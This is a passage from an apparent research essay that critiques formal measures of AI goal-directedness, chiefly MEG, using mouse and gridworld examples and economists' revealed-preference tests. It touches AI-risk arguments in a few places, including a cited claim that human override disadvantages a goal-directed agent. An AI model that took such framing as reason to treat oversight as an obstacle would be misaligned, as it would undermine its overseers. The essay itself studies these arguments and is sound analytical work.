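If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best policy would on goals with up to 101 stages, a transition probability of 0.5 can be estimated from its behaviour to within 0.1. The behaviour of agents that are competent only at goals they can reach in one step need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) weakens the assumptions further to cover agents that see only part of their environment or act at random.

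Richens and colleagues emphasise that they don't assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent that succeeds half as often as it could is far from maximising anything, and it can have gaps in its preferences as long as it does well enough at the goals we give it. This is useful for risk arguments because some of the worry about advanced AI depends on systems knowing the long-term effects of their actions, and that knowledge seems to follow from broad competence alone. Whether such a system would use it for a goal of its own is a separate question.

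### Full marks for a short program

A low competence score can refute the claim that a model pursues its assigned goal as well as it can, but not the claim that it maximises something, because the score depends on which goal the experimenter named and a low one doesn't rule out any other goal. For example, a mouse that could always find the cheese but always avoids it gets a negative score on Everitt and colleagues' formula, yet it is as good a maximiser as the mouse that scores 1.

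Measuring performance doesn't require assuming that the system maximises anything, because the best achievable result is only a standard of comparison. But someone who attributes a shortfall to lack of drive has to assume that a system fully committed to the goal would have done as well as its skills allow. That assumption rules out a committed satisficer, which might stop building a tower once it is high enough.

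Everitt and colleagues give rival explanations the least attention. The only one they include is random action, which a program a few lines long could beat by measuring each block twenty times, averaging the readings and stacking the two highest. This program would score about 1 in Information Gathering, and it would still stack the highest blocks if we changed the task to building the lowest tower. A language model would probably respond to the new instruction, but that is because we told it the new goal. To learn what it pursues without being told, we would have to leave the goal out of the prompt and infer one from its behaviour.

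## Fit a utility function to the behaviour

To infer a goal from behaviour, we need to know what behaviour each possible goal would produce. MacDermott and colleagues work this out for utility functions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how much better than chance a utility function predicts a policy. The researcher can choose the utility function or let a computer search for the one that fits best.

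### Predicting an imperfect mouse

A single wrong turn refutes the prediction that a mouse will always go to the cheese, so we also need predictions for less competent cheese-seekers. MacDermott and colleagues make one for each expected utility that some policy can attain. Many policies may attain the same expected utility, so the prediction is the most random of them.

They measure randomness by entropy. For our mouse, this is the negative of the average log-probability score of a forecaster who knows the policy. Suppose one mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time on either side, and another always finds it on the left but only 60% of the time on the right. Both succeed 80% of the time overall, but the first mouse has an entropy of 0.50 and the second 0.34. Wanting cheese doesn't explain why the second mouse favours the left, so the prediction leaves that preference out.

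For a single choice, the policies selected in this way all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, EU(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, EU(a',s)}}$$

where *EU*(*a*, *s*) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*. The number β sets how strongly utility influences the choice. At zero the mouse picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. If β is negative, it favours the worst action. For longer tasks, a similar formula takes later choices into account.

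MEG is the best average score that any of these policies gets for predicting the behaviour, minus the score of uniform guessing:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; E_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

where *n*<sub>t</sub> is the number of options at step *t*. Take the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, with utilities of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which makes going to the cheese four times as likely as going away from it. Its average score is −0.50. Uniform guessing gets −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the prediction keeps improving as β grows and its score approaches 0, so MEG is 0.69.

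| The mouse's policy | Expected utility | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always to the cheese | 1 | 0.69 |
| To the cheese four times in five | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 |
| To the cheese one time in five | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| Always away from the cheese | −1 | 0.69 |

MEG gives a mouse that never gets the cheese the same score as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a level of performance is accidental, and they mention that scores for below-chance performance could be made negative. But reversing every utility leaves the unsigned score unchanged, so MEG can't distinguish an agent that loves cheese from Armstrong and Mindermann's agent, which hates cheese and always does what it will like least.

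### What a score means

Doubling every utility doesn't change MEG, because halving β restores the original predictions. This corrects a fault in a simpler method, which fixes β at 1. Under that method, the mouse that always goes to the cheese gets a predictive score of −0.13, and doubling the utilities raises it to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour hasn't changed.

MEG is zero for a utility that the system can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing, which is already the baseline for MEG. A constant utility function therefore scores zero. This improves on asking whether a policy is optimal for some utility function, since every policy is optimal for a constant one.

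A policy scores highly only if it is hard to match by luck. Suppose a mouse stands at the entrance to four corridors, one of which contains cheese. If the mouse always takes that corridor, its MEG is ln 4, or 1.39. If two corridors contain cheese and the mouse always takes one of them, its MEG for cheese is only 0.69, because a random choice would succeed half the time.

MEG's upper limit grows with the number of decisions, so we can't compare scores across tasks of different sizes. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than purely random, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect it.

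When the researcher names the utility function, the score depends only on the expected utility the system achieves. The fitting algorithm raises β while the system gets more utility than the predicted policy and lowers it while the system gets less. The lopsided mouse therefore also scores 0.19, although someone who had noticed that it favours the left could predict it much better. This version of MEG is a competence score on a different scale, with the same strength and weakness. The mouse that always turns left can fail it, but only because we decided beforehand that the goal was cheese.

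### Letting the computer choose the goal

Often we don't know what a system might be after. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that we suspect of trying to influence its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. We then choose a utility class, which is the set of functions the computer may pick from, and take the highest score that any of them gets:

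$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \text{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

We can also choose only the target variables, the features of the world that the utility depends on, and let the class contain every utility function over them. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the computer has three distinct functions to choose from. It has more if the targets include the mouse's final position and where the cheese was.

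| The mouse's policy | Target: getting the cheese | Target: final position | Targets: final position and where the cheese was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| To the cheese four times in five | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the cheese-seeker and the mouse that always turns left both get full marks, because some utility function fits each of them exactly. We can find such a function for any policy that never gives an action zero probability. Let the utility of taking action *a* in situation *s* be ln π(*a* | *s*), and set β to 1. The predicted policy is then π itself, and no forecast can do better than that. For a single decision with *n* options, the score comes to

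$$\text{MEG} = \ln n - H(\pi)$$

where *H*(π) is the policy's entropy. (Deterministic policies reach the same limit as β grows.) So with a rich enough class, MEG measures how predictable the system is. The mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five gets 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, and would get the same score if it went left four times in five for no reason at all.

Orseau and colleagues' agent forecaster divides its probability among all the goals on its list, so a long list carries a penalty: each goal gets less probability. MEG keeps only the best function and applies no penalty for the number searched. Adding functions to the class, or variables to the list of targets, can therefore raise the MEG score but never lower it.

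Researchers sometimes have good reasons to add variables. Suppose a lamp signals which of two chambers a trained mouse should enter, and each signal comes up half the time. If the only target is the chamber, the mouse looks random and scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues say that to see the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions, we have to include the instruction among the targets. The obedient mouse then scores 0.69. But so does a mouse that enters the chamber the lamp doesn't signal, or one that ignores the lamp and always enters the same chamber.

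### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would have taken it. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the version with an unknown utility, they trained a small neural network to assign each square a utility so as to best predict the agent's behaviour.

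In one experiment they took an optimal policy and replaced some of its moves with random ones.

| Share of random moves | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the moves become more random, which is what we'd want from a measure of goal-directedness. This also shows that the measure can return a low score even when it searches for a utility function. But the systems with low scores were mostly random, and the experiment didn't include a predictable system with no goal.

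The two columns also differ greatly. The policy with 10% random moves makes the best move for the true reward at least nine times in ten, yet it scores only 2.4 for that reward, compared with 37.8 for a fully optimal policy in the other experiment. The likely reason is that MEG assumes a system makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy is as likely to slip towards the cliff as away from it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn more generally that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference if we assume that mistakes are random noise of this kind. The fitted utility predicts the policy far better than the true reward does, so it must be a different function, although the experimenters built the policy from the true reward.

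In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and used an optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by about half, apart from a small rise at the end, because more policies do well when the goal is large. The score for the fitted utility stays high. (With one goal square it is below the score for the true reward, which shouldn't happen if the search had found the best function. The algorithm guarantees only a lower bound, since training a neural network can get stuck.)

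MacDermott and colleagues explain that the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares and rarely visits the others. The fitted utility therefore rewards only the nearest ones. Fewer policies do well at this narrower goal, so doing well at it counts as stronger evidence of goal-directedness.

We know this narrower goal is wrong because the experimenters chose the reward, but we wouldn't know that with an unfamiliar system. Whenever an agent takes a convenient route to a broad goal, it will look as if it is pursuing something more specific, and the search will select the specific goal because it scores higher. In the example with four corridors, suppose a mouse wants cheese and always takes corridor one, the nearer of the two that contain it. The mouse scores 0.69 for cheese, but 1.39 for "be at the end of corridor one".

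The two attributions lead to different predictions if we block corridor one. A mouse that wants cheese will go to the other corridor that has some, while a mouse that cares only about the end of corridor one has no reason to prefer any of the remaining three. We can't use MEG to choose between these predictions, since it covers only the situations the system usually meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore get arbitrarily different scores. If they differ in their first move, they may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment.

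### How the argument goes round in a circle

Suppose somebody now uses a fitted score to support the claim that capable agents maximise something. The reasoning might go like this:

1. We want to know whether capable agents maximise some utility function.
2. To measure this, we define pursuing a goal as maximising a utility function, more or less reliably.
3. We don't know which function a system has, so we search a utility class and keep the function that best predicts its behaviour.
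4. The class is rich enough to contain, for any deterministic policy, a function that predicts it perfectly.
5. The best-fitting function predicts the system well, so the system gets a high score.
6. We conclude that the system maximises that function, and count it as evidence that capable agents maximise something.

Step 4 guarantees step 5 for every deterministic system, before we observe any of them. We would have reached the same conclusion if we had replaced the capable agent with a music box. This is the same as the general triviality result, except that it includes a numerical score.

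A low score doesn't necessarily break the circle. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be misleadingly low if a policy is directed towards a variable that nobody measured, and that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. This is sensible advice, but it lets a defender of maximisation answer every low score by adding variables and returning to step 3. Since added variables never lower the score, she will eventually get a high one from any system that isn't mostly random. If she treats high scores as confirmation and low scores as a reason to keep looking, no result can count against her view.

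Other work besides MEG defines goal pursuit as maximisation, as step 2 does. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but it assumes that the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. They doubt that these assumptions hold for agents built from language models.

MacDermott and colleagues don't make the circular argument. They say we should think of MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. The problem arises when someone else needs a premise about maximisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, requires only that maximising or nearly maximising some objective function approximates the agent's behaviour well. It cites formal measures of goal-directedness to show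 that this property can be defined and quantified, and adds that they make the interpretation explicit by stating the candidate objectives. They do state the candidates, but the list can still be so long that every predictable system fits one of them. To support the premise about advanced AI, someone would have to specify a list that some predictable systems don't fit, and then show that advanced AI fits it.

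### Leaving out the system's own actions

MacDermott and colleagues say that any measure of goal-directedness has to avoid the trivial result in which every policy maximises a function tailored to it. They do this by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables and using, for example, only the states of its environment. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful.

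This works in some environments. Suppose a mouse enters a room by a north door or a south door, with equal probability, and turns left or right into an east or west chamber. A mouse that always turns left reaches the west chamber if it entered from the south, and the east chamber if it entered from the north. If the only target is the final chamber, no utility function predicts this mouse better than chance, so it scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the west chamber scores 0.69. The test is no longer circular, because a deterministic policy can score 0.

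In the original grid, though, turning left always puts the mouse on the left, so we can infer its action from its position. Leaving the action out of the targets therefore changes nothing, and the mouse that always turns left still gets the maximum score for having the goal of being there. The same happens in the room with two doors if we add the door to the targets. So the exclusion helps only if we can't work out from the targets what the system did and what it was responding to. That depends on the environment as well as on which targets we list.

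If we leave out a language model's text, we have to measure what happens after somebody reads it or a computer acts on it, and a transcript isn't enough for that. MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG requires being able to run various policies in the environment, because we need to know what other behaviour would have achieved. They also expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments.

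A footnote in the MEG paper suggests penalising complicated utility functions instead, but the paper doesn't develop the idea. A penalty would certainly rule out a function that is just a long table of everything the system does. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against relying on simplicity is weaker here than for inverse reinforcement learning in general, because MEG fixes how utilities lead to actions and so rules out their planner that ignores its rewards. But their method of constructing a reward function to reproduce any policy still works, and that function takes about as long to describe as the policy. A penalty therefore removes complicated habits but leaves simple ones, such as always turning left.

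### Random guessing is an easy opponent

Even with well-chosen targets, MEG compares the utility function only with uniform guessing, and anything regular can beat that. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, and say we can understand it as having the goal "set the temperature to 20°". If the thermostat could have chosen any of ten temperatures, its MEG with the room's temperature as the target would be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible score. The temperature isn't one of the thermostat's actions, so the rule about leaving those out doesn't help. We could describe the fault in a few words, so a complexity penalty wouldn't help much either.

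Orseau and colleagues' circling triangle is a slightly harder case. If it circles a block of four squares on an open grid, and the utility depends only on which square it is in, a function that rewards those four squares predicts that it will stay on them. Two of the four possible moves do that at every step, so the function gives the triangle's actual move a probability of 1/2, where guessing gives it 1/4. The triangle therefore scores 0.69 nats per move, half the maximum, even though its habit has nothing to do with wanting to be on those squares. If the utility can also depend on the triangle's last move, a function that rewards turning the same way every time gives it the full 1.39 nats.

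A forecaster who had learned the habit would also predict the triangle perfectly. MEG would still be 1.39, because the calculation doesn't use her prediction. To test whether the utility function explains anything the habit doesn't, we'd have to subtract her score instead of the guesser's, and on this path the difference would be zero. MEG's high score is evidence that the triangle isn't moving at random, but it can't favour maximisation over habit, since both predict the same moves.

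### Missing cheese and immovable stones

Rajcic and Søgaard make a different criticism of MEG. They conclude from their example of a mouse in a grid without cheese that, under the unqualified definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

The zero-influence result implies the opposite, because such a mouse has a MEG of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But MEG measures an amount of evidence, not a percentage of the best possible score, and a mouse in an empty grid provides no evidence. They are right that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, since a hungry mouse still wants cheese after we take the cheese away. MacDermott and colleagues agree, so this objection doesn't seem to undermine the measure.

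Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the same result may also rule out the stone that craves cheese but can't move. That depends on whether the modeller decides that the stone is unable to move or merely never does. In the first case, the stone "chooses" between moves that have no effect, and it scores 0. In the second, it can stay, go left or go right, and always stays. A utility function that rewards staying put then predicts its behaviour perfectly, so it scores ln 3, or about 1.10. Dennett's lectern, which supposedly wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world, would pass in the same way.

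Their third example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the zero-influence result may or may not apply, depending on what we mean by affecting a utility function. The mouse's move affects its path, so a graph could contain arrows from the move to the outcome. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. If the utility depends only on whether the black hole swallows the mouse, MEG is 0 however we draw the graph. MEG can be positive only if the utility depends on something else, such as the side from which the mouse falls in.

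The objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. Rajcic and Søgaard treat the choice between "this piece of cheese" and "any cheese" as a matter of ambiguity, but the CliffWorld results suggest a worse problem. When one goal is a narrower version of another and the system happens to achieve both, MEG often gives the narrower one a higher score, even though it was the wrong goal in CliffWorld.

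A theorem in the MEG paper reveals a similar bias towards more immediate goals. Suppose the mouse's move affects its hunger only through the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high with the cheese as the target as with hunger as the target. So comparing the two scores can never show that the mouse wants to stop being hungry rather than wanting the cheese for its own sake. For the same reason, a high score for what a system achieves today is not evidence that it cares about what happens next week.

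The theorem is more useful in the other direction. If a system affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, a near-zero score for tomorrow implies a near-zero score for next week. This could count against the claim that an AI system pursues far-reaching outcomes before those outcomes occur. But the target variables would have to include every feature of tomorrow through which the system affects next week, and including that many variables may be enough to give any predictable system a high score.

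## Check whether the fit could have failed

MEG and other utility-fitted measures are tests only if some policies would score badly. The one-move mouse has only four deterministic policies, so we can score each one and check whether any do badly before we watch the mouse.

### Four policies, three lists of targets

| Policy | Target: cheese obtained | Target: final position | Targets: final position and cheese location |
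|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first column, utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, so every utility function predicts that it goes towards the cheese with the same probability *p* on both sides. The best *p* is 1 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese and 0 for one that always goes away from it. Either prediction is perfect, so it beats guessing by the full 0.69. A mouse that always goes left moves towards the cheese in half the trials, so the average score is

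$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

This is highest at *p* = ½, which is the same as guessing, so MEG is 0. The calculation for always going right is identical.

In the second column, each function predicts a fixed probability of going left, wherever the cheese is. These functions can perfectly predict the two mice with a favourite side, but they can do no better than guessing for the other two, because those mice go left half the time.

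In the third column, a function can give a separate utility to each combination of the mouse's position and the cheese's. For each cheese position (left or right), either mouse position can have the higher utility, regardless of the ranking for the other cheese position. That gives four possible pairs of rankings, one for each policy, so all four mice get the maximum score.

A researcher who lists only the cheese therefore has a test that two of the four policies fail. If she lists both variables, no deterministic mouse can fail. She can also make the first test stricter, so that three of the four policies fail, by saying beforehand that the mouse likes cheese and counting worse-than-chance performance as negative.

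Watching the mouse in more situations makes the test harder to pass only if the utility class doesn't grow too. Suppose the mouse faces the same choice in ten different rooms. There are now 20 situations and just over a million deterministic policies, and only two of them get the maximum score when the cheese is the target. If the targets are the room, position and cheese location together, every policy does.

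Random policies need checking too, because fitting inflates their scores when there are few trials. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over recorded runs gives an unbiased estimate of MEG. That is true if we fix the prediction beforehand, but not if we fit β to the same runs. A coin-tossing mouse has a true score of 0. If we watch ten trials and fit β to them, its score for cheese averages 0.05, and about one time in nine it reaches 0.19, the true score of the mouse that finds the cheese four times in five. With both variables as targets and five trials on each side, the coin-tossing mouse averages 0.12.

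### Two trips to the market

Economists also fit utility functions to behaviour, and they have dealt with this problem for decades using a method called revealed preference. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, we infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the second would have left her with money to spare, she must like the first strictly more, since she could have bought the second and something extra. We then check whether these inferences contradict each other.

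Suppose a shopper spends $3 on apples and pears on each of two days. On the first day apples cost $1 a kilo and pears $2, and on the second day the prices are the other way round. If she buys *x* kilos of apples and *y* kilos of pears, her budgets are

$$x + 2y = 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2x + y = 3$$

On the first day she buys 0.5 kilos of apples and 1.25 of pears. On the second she buys 1.25 of apples and 0.5 of pears. The second basket would have cost only $2.25 on the first day, so she prefers the first basket. But the first basket would have cost only $2.25 on the second day, so she also prefers the second. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can fit both purchases.

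To see how often this happens, we can calculate what each basket would have cost on the other day. A first-day basket with *x* kilos of apples contains (3 − *x*)/2 kilos of pears, so on the second day it would have cost

$$2x + \frac{3-x}{2} = 1.5 + 1.5x$$

This is below $3 only if *x* is below 1. Likewise, the second-day basket would have been cheaper on the first day only if it contains less than a kilo of pears. The choices are inconsistent only if both are true (ignoring ties at exactly one kilo). Someone who picks a random point on each budget buys between 0 and 3 kilos of apples on the first day, so she has a one in three chance of buying less than one. The same is true of pears on the second day, so her choices will be inconsistent 1 time in 9.

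With more purchases, contradictions can run through longer chains of baskets. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules these out too. It says that if a chain of choices shows that one basket is at least as good as another, then she must never have bought the second when the first would have left her with money to spare. According to Afriat's theorem, which Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, set out in full, a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when some utility function that always values more goods fits them. Equivalently, we can find a utility level *U*<sub>t</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub> for each purchase such that, for every pair *s* and *t*,

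$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (q_s - q_t)$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the list of prices, *q*<sub>t</sub> is the basket, and λ<sub>t</sub> is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to the shopper at the time. For our shopper, the inequalities require each basket's utility to be lower than the other's by 0.75 times a positive number, which is impossible. A computer can check such inequalities quickly, even for many purchases, without anyone having to guess the shape of the utility function.

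This test can fail because economists limit which utility functions are allowed before they look at the purchases. They assume that utility depends only on the basket, that the function is the same on both days, and that more is better, which rules out indifference between all baskets.

Even so, some of what economists usually assume goes untested. They often add that utility is concave, which roughly means that each extra kilo is worth less than the one before. Crawford and De Rock point out that if any utility function that rises with the quantity of goods fits the purchases, then a concave one does too. A shopper's consistent purchases are therefore no evidence that her utility is concave.

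### How often would a random shopper pass?

If a random shopper would break the axiom only one time in nine, we learn little from finding that a real shopper is consistent. In the 1980s, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed that researchers report this rate, called the test's power against random choice. To estimate it, they simulate shoppers who choose at random from the budgets in the experiment and calculate the share who break the axiom.

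The test's power depends on where the budgets cross. If prices stay in proportion and only income rises, the budgets never cross and nobody's choices can be inconsistent. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, mention that tests on yearly household data may be weak because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly steady.

People often do fail in laboratories, where experimenters can choose the budgets. Andreoni and colleagues review an experiment with eight goods in which 57% of subjects broke the axiom, though few broke it badly. In another they review, with six kinds of orange juice, 30% broke it. Second-graders choosing between chips and juice did worse than sixth-graders, who did about as well as college students. In another study, even very drunk people chose fairly consistently, so passing doesn't seem to require much reflection.

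A single mistake is enough to fail, so researchers often allow small errors. Afriat suggested measuring how much of each budget we would have to ignore to remove every contradiction. For our shopper this is a quarter, because each basket would have cost 75% of the other day's budget, so her efficiency index is 0.75. Researchers commonly pass anyone with an index of at least 0.95. This allows for the mistakes real people make, but it also lets more random choosers pass.

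The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to weigh one against the other. His measure of predictive success, which Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, derives from axioms, is

$$m = r - a$$

where *r* is the share of observations that the theory gets right and *a* is the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows everything scores 0, because it is always right and couldn't have been wrong. On our two budgets the axiom allows 8/9 of the possible pairs of choices, so even if every shopper passed, *m* would be only 0.11.

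Selten also considered dividing *r* by *a*, which rewards narrow predictions much more. Suppose one theory allows a thousandth of the possible outcomes and is right 1% of the time, and another allows half of them and is always right. The first scores higher if we divide (10 to 2) but lower if we subtract (0.009 to 0.5).

We can apply Selten's measure to two experiments that Andreoni and colleagues analyse. In the first, subjects divided money between themselves and someone else, and giving was cheaper in some rounds than in others. In the second, they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. We use the share of random choosers who pass as *a*.

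| Experiment | Standard | Subjects who pass | Random choosers who pass | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | No errors | 91% | 25% | 0.66 |
| Giving | Index of at least 0.95 | 98% | 41% | 0.57 |
| Gambles | No errors | 56% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Gambles | Index of at least 0.95 | 86% | 20% | 0.66 |

Maximisation fits the giving experiment better than the gambling experiment if we allow no errors, but the order reverses if we allow small ones. Someone who decided how much error to allow after seeing the results could have reported whichever order she preferred.

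Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, applied Selten's measure to a large panel of Spanish households to find out whether consistent purchases are a success for the theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They report that the answer can radically change how well economic theory appears to do.

The number of purchases matters as well as the budgets. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many purchases we need to detect a shopper who departs from maximisation by a given amount. In simulations, they distorted the choices of ideal maximisers and increased the number of purchases until the test rejected at least 90% of the distorted shoppers. When the distortions were small, the test of plain utility maximisation needed a large sample. The test of expected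 utility maximisation needed only a modest one, because expected utility maximisation is a stronger claim and choices can contradict it in more ways.

Their guarantees assume that purchases change smoothly with prices and income, and that we know a limit on how fast they can change. They admit that the limit may be hard to find in practice. Our mouse doesn't satisfy the condition anyway, because it switches sides all at once when the odds of finding cheese change.

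### Shoppers with habits

Most people who doubt maximisation think people follow habits rather than choose at random. A test with high power against random choice may have no power against habits.

Suppose three shoppers never think about what they like. The first always spends half her money on apples and half on pears, so she buys 1.5 kilos of apples and 0.75 of pears on the first day, and the reverse on the second. She is consistent on these budgets and would be on any others, because her rule happens to maximise the product of the two quantities, *xy*. The second always buys whichever fruit is cheaper, which maximises their sum, *x* + *y*. The third always buys the more expensive fruit, perhaps because she thinks it must be better. She buys 1.5 kilos of pears on the first day and 1.5 of apples on the second, so she fails the consistency test.

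The test can therefore refute maximisation for the third shopper, though she is as predictable as the others. The first shopper would pass the test however many budgets we added, because her rule is already in the utility class. We can call her a maximiser, but then we can't use her purchases as evidence that she weighs up what she wants.

Andreoni and colleagues also object that random choosers spread themselves over the whole budget, while real people don't. If two budgets cross at a point where nobody wants to buy, we catch plenty of random choosers but wouldn't catch a real person who was inconsistent. They suggest building imaginary subjects from real choices instead. Suppose one person buys 0.5 kilos of apples on the first day and 2 kilos of pears on the second, and another buys 2 kilos of apples and then 0.5 kilos of pears, with each spending the rest of the $3 on the other fruit.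 Both are consistent. If we draw each day's choice at random from these two people's choices, a quarter of our imaginary subjects buy 0.5 kilos of apples on the first day and 0.5 kilos of pears on the second, and fail. If everyone had bought at least 1.5 kilos of apples on the first day, none would fail, although we'd still catch one random chooser in nine.

This version also has a fault, because it ignores differences in taste. Mixing an apple-lover's choices with a pear-lover's makes the imaginary subjects more erratic than a real person would be. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also try a version that mostly mixes the choices of people who behaved alike on the other budgets.

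### Boland's objection

In *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1981), the economist Lawrence Boland argued that economists' debate about whether people really maximise couldn't be settled. A critic can show that someone's choices don't maximise a particular function, but a defender can always reply that the person is maximising another function that the critic hasn't considered. The defender can give this reply even if the hypothesis is false. Boland later explained that he was asking whether anyone could ever defeat this defence, not whether the hypothesis is falsifiable.

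In one reply to his paper, Boylan and O'Gorman (1987) criticised his defence of the hypothesis. They mention attacks on the hypothesis by economists of the Austrian school, and empirical criticisms that came out of the work of Harvey Leibenstein and Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing.

Afriat's theorem gives a more direct answer. When our shopper contradicts herself, no utility function over apples and pears can fit her choices if it ranks more fruit higher and stays the same on both days. We therefore don't have to reject such functions one at a time as the defender proposes them.

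She can still excuse a failure by going outside the class. She might say that the shopper's tastes changed overnight, or that the shopper also enjoys chatting with the stallholder, which nobody recorded. Crawford and De Rock report Hal Varian's result that if the prices or quantities of even one good are entirely missing, we can always fill them in so that the purchases fit a utility function, which means the test can never fail.

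So Boland is right about the claim that she maximises something, but wrong about the claim that she maximises a stable function of the fruit she buys. A researcher who blames a low MEG score on an unmeasured variable is using the same defence. The researcher may be correct, but until she measures the variable and runs new trials, her explanation is no better supported than the story about the stallholder.

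### Predicting choices that the fit never used

A utility function fitted to some choices may fail to predict others, so choices held out of the fitting are a good test of it.

Suppose the shopper instead buys 2 kilos of apples and 0.5 of pears on the first day, and 0.5 of apples and 2 of pears on the second. These purchases are consistent. On the third day both fruits cost $1 a kilo and she has $2.50, exactly enough for either of her earlier baskets. If she now buys 2.2 kilos of apples and 0.3 of pears, she contradicts herself, because that basket would have cost only $2.80 on the first day, when she spent $3 on her first basket. Buying more than 2 kilos of either fruit always leads to a contradiction, so the theory predicts that she will buy between 0.5 and 2 kilos of apples. Someone choosing at random would buy an amount outside that range 40% of the time.

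We can fit a utility function to the mouse's choices in trials with the cheese on the left, then use it to predict its choices in trials with the cheese on the right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and one that always goes left would both go left in every trial of the first set.

| Targets | Prediction when the cheese is on the right | Mouse that goes towards the cheese | Mouse that always goes left |
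|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese obtained | Goes right | Correct | Wrong |
| Final position | Goes left | Wrong | Correct |
| Final position and cheese location | None | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

The class in the last row could fit all four policies, but it can't predict what the agent will do when the cheese is on the right. From the first trials, we can infer how to rank left and right only when the cheese is on the left. If we had used a neural network as the utility function, as MacDermott and colleagues did, it would have made a prediction, but that prediction would depend on how the network generalises, and we would need to test it like any other.

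Held-out scores can also be negative, whereas MEG never falls below zero, because β can always be set to 0. Suppose that after the first trials we predict that the mouse will do what the function recommends 95% of the time. Each time it does, we gain 0.64 nats over guessing. Each time it does the opposite, we lose 2.30, so a researcher who has confidently fitted the wrong goal will find out quickly.

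MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar for separating true goals from spurious ones, but leave it for future work. True goals should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, while spurious ones may have fitted only because they were temporarily correlated with the true ones.

It won't expose every habit, though, because habits generalise too, sometimes better than goals do. In the middle row, "be on the left" correctly predicts what a mouse with a fixed habit will do on new trials.

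### Giving a rule the same chances

To find out whether a utility function explains more than a habit does, we have to specify the habit and compare the two. Statistical tests don't always do this. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) assume that a consumer behaves randomly unless the data show that she approximately maximises utility. This is stricter than the usual test, which only checks that her choices don't contradict utility maximisation. But the alternative is still random behaviour, as it is for MEG, so a shopper with regular habits could pass.

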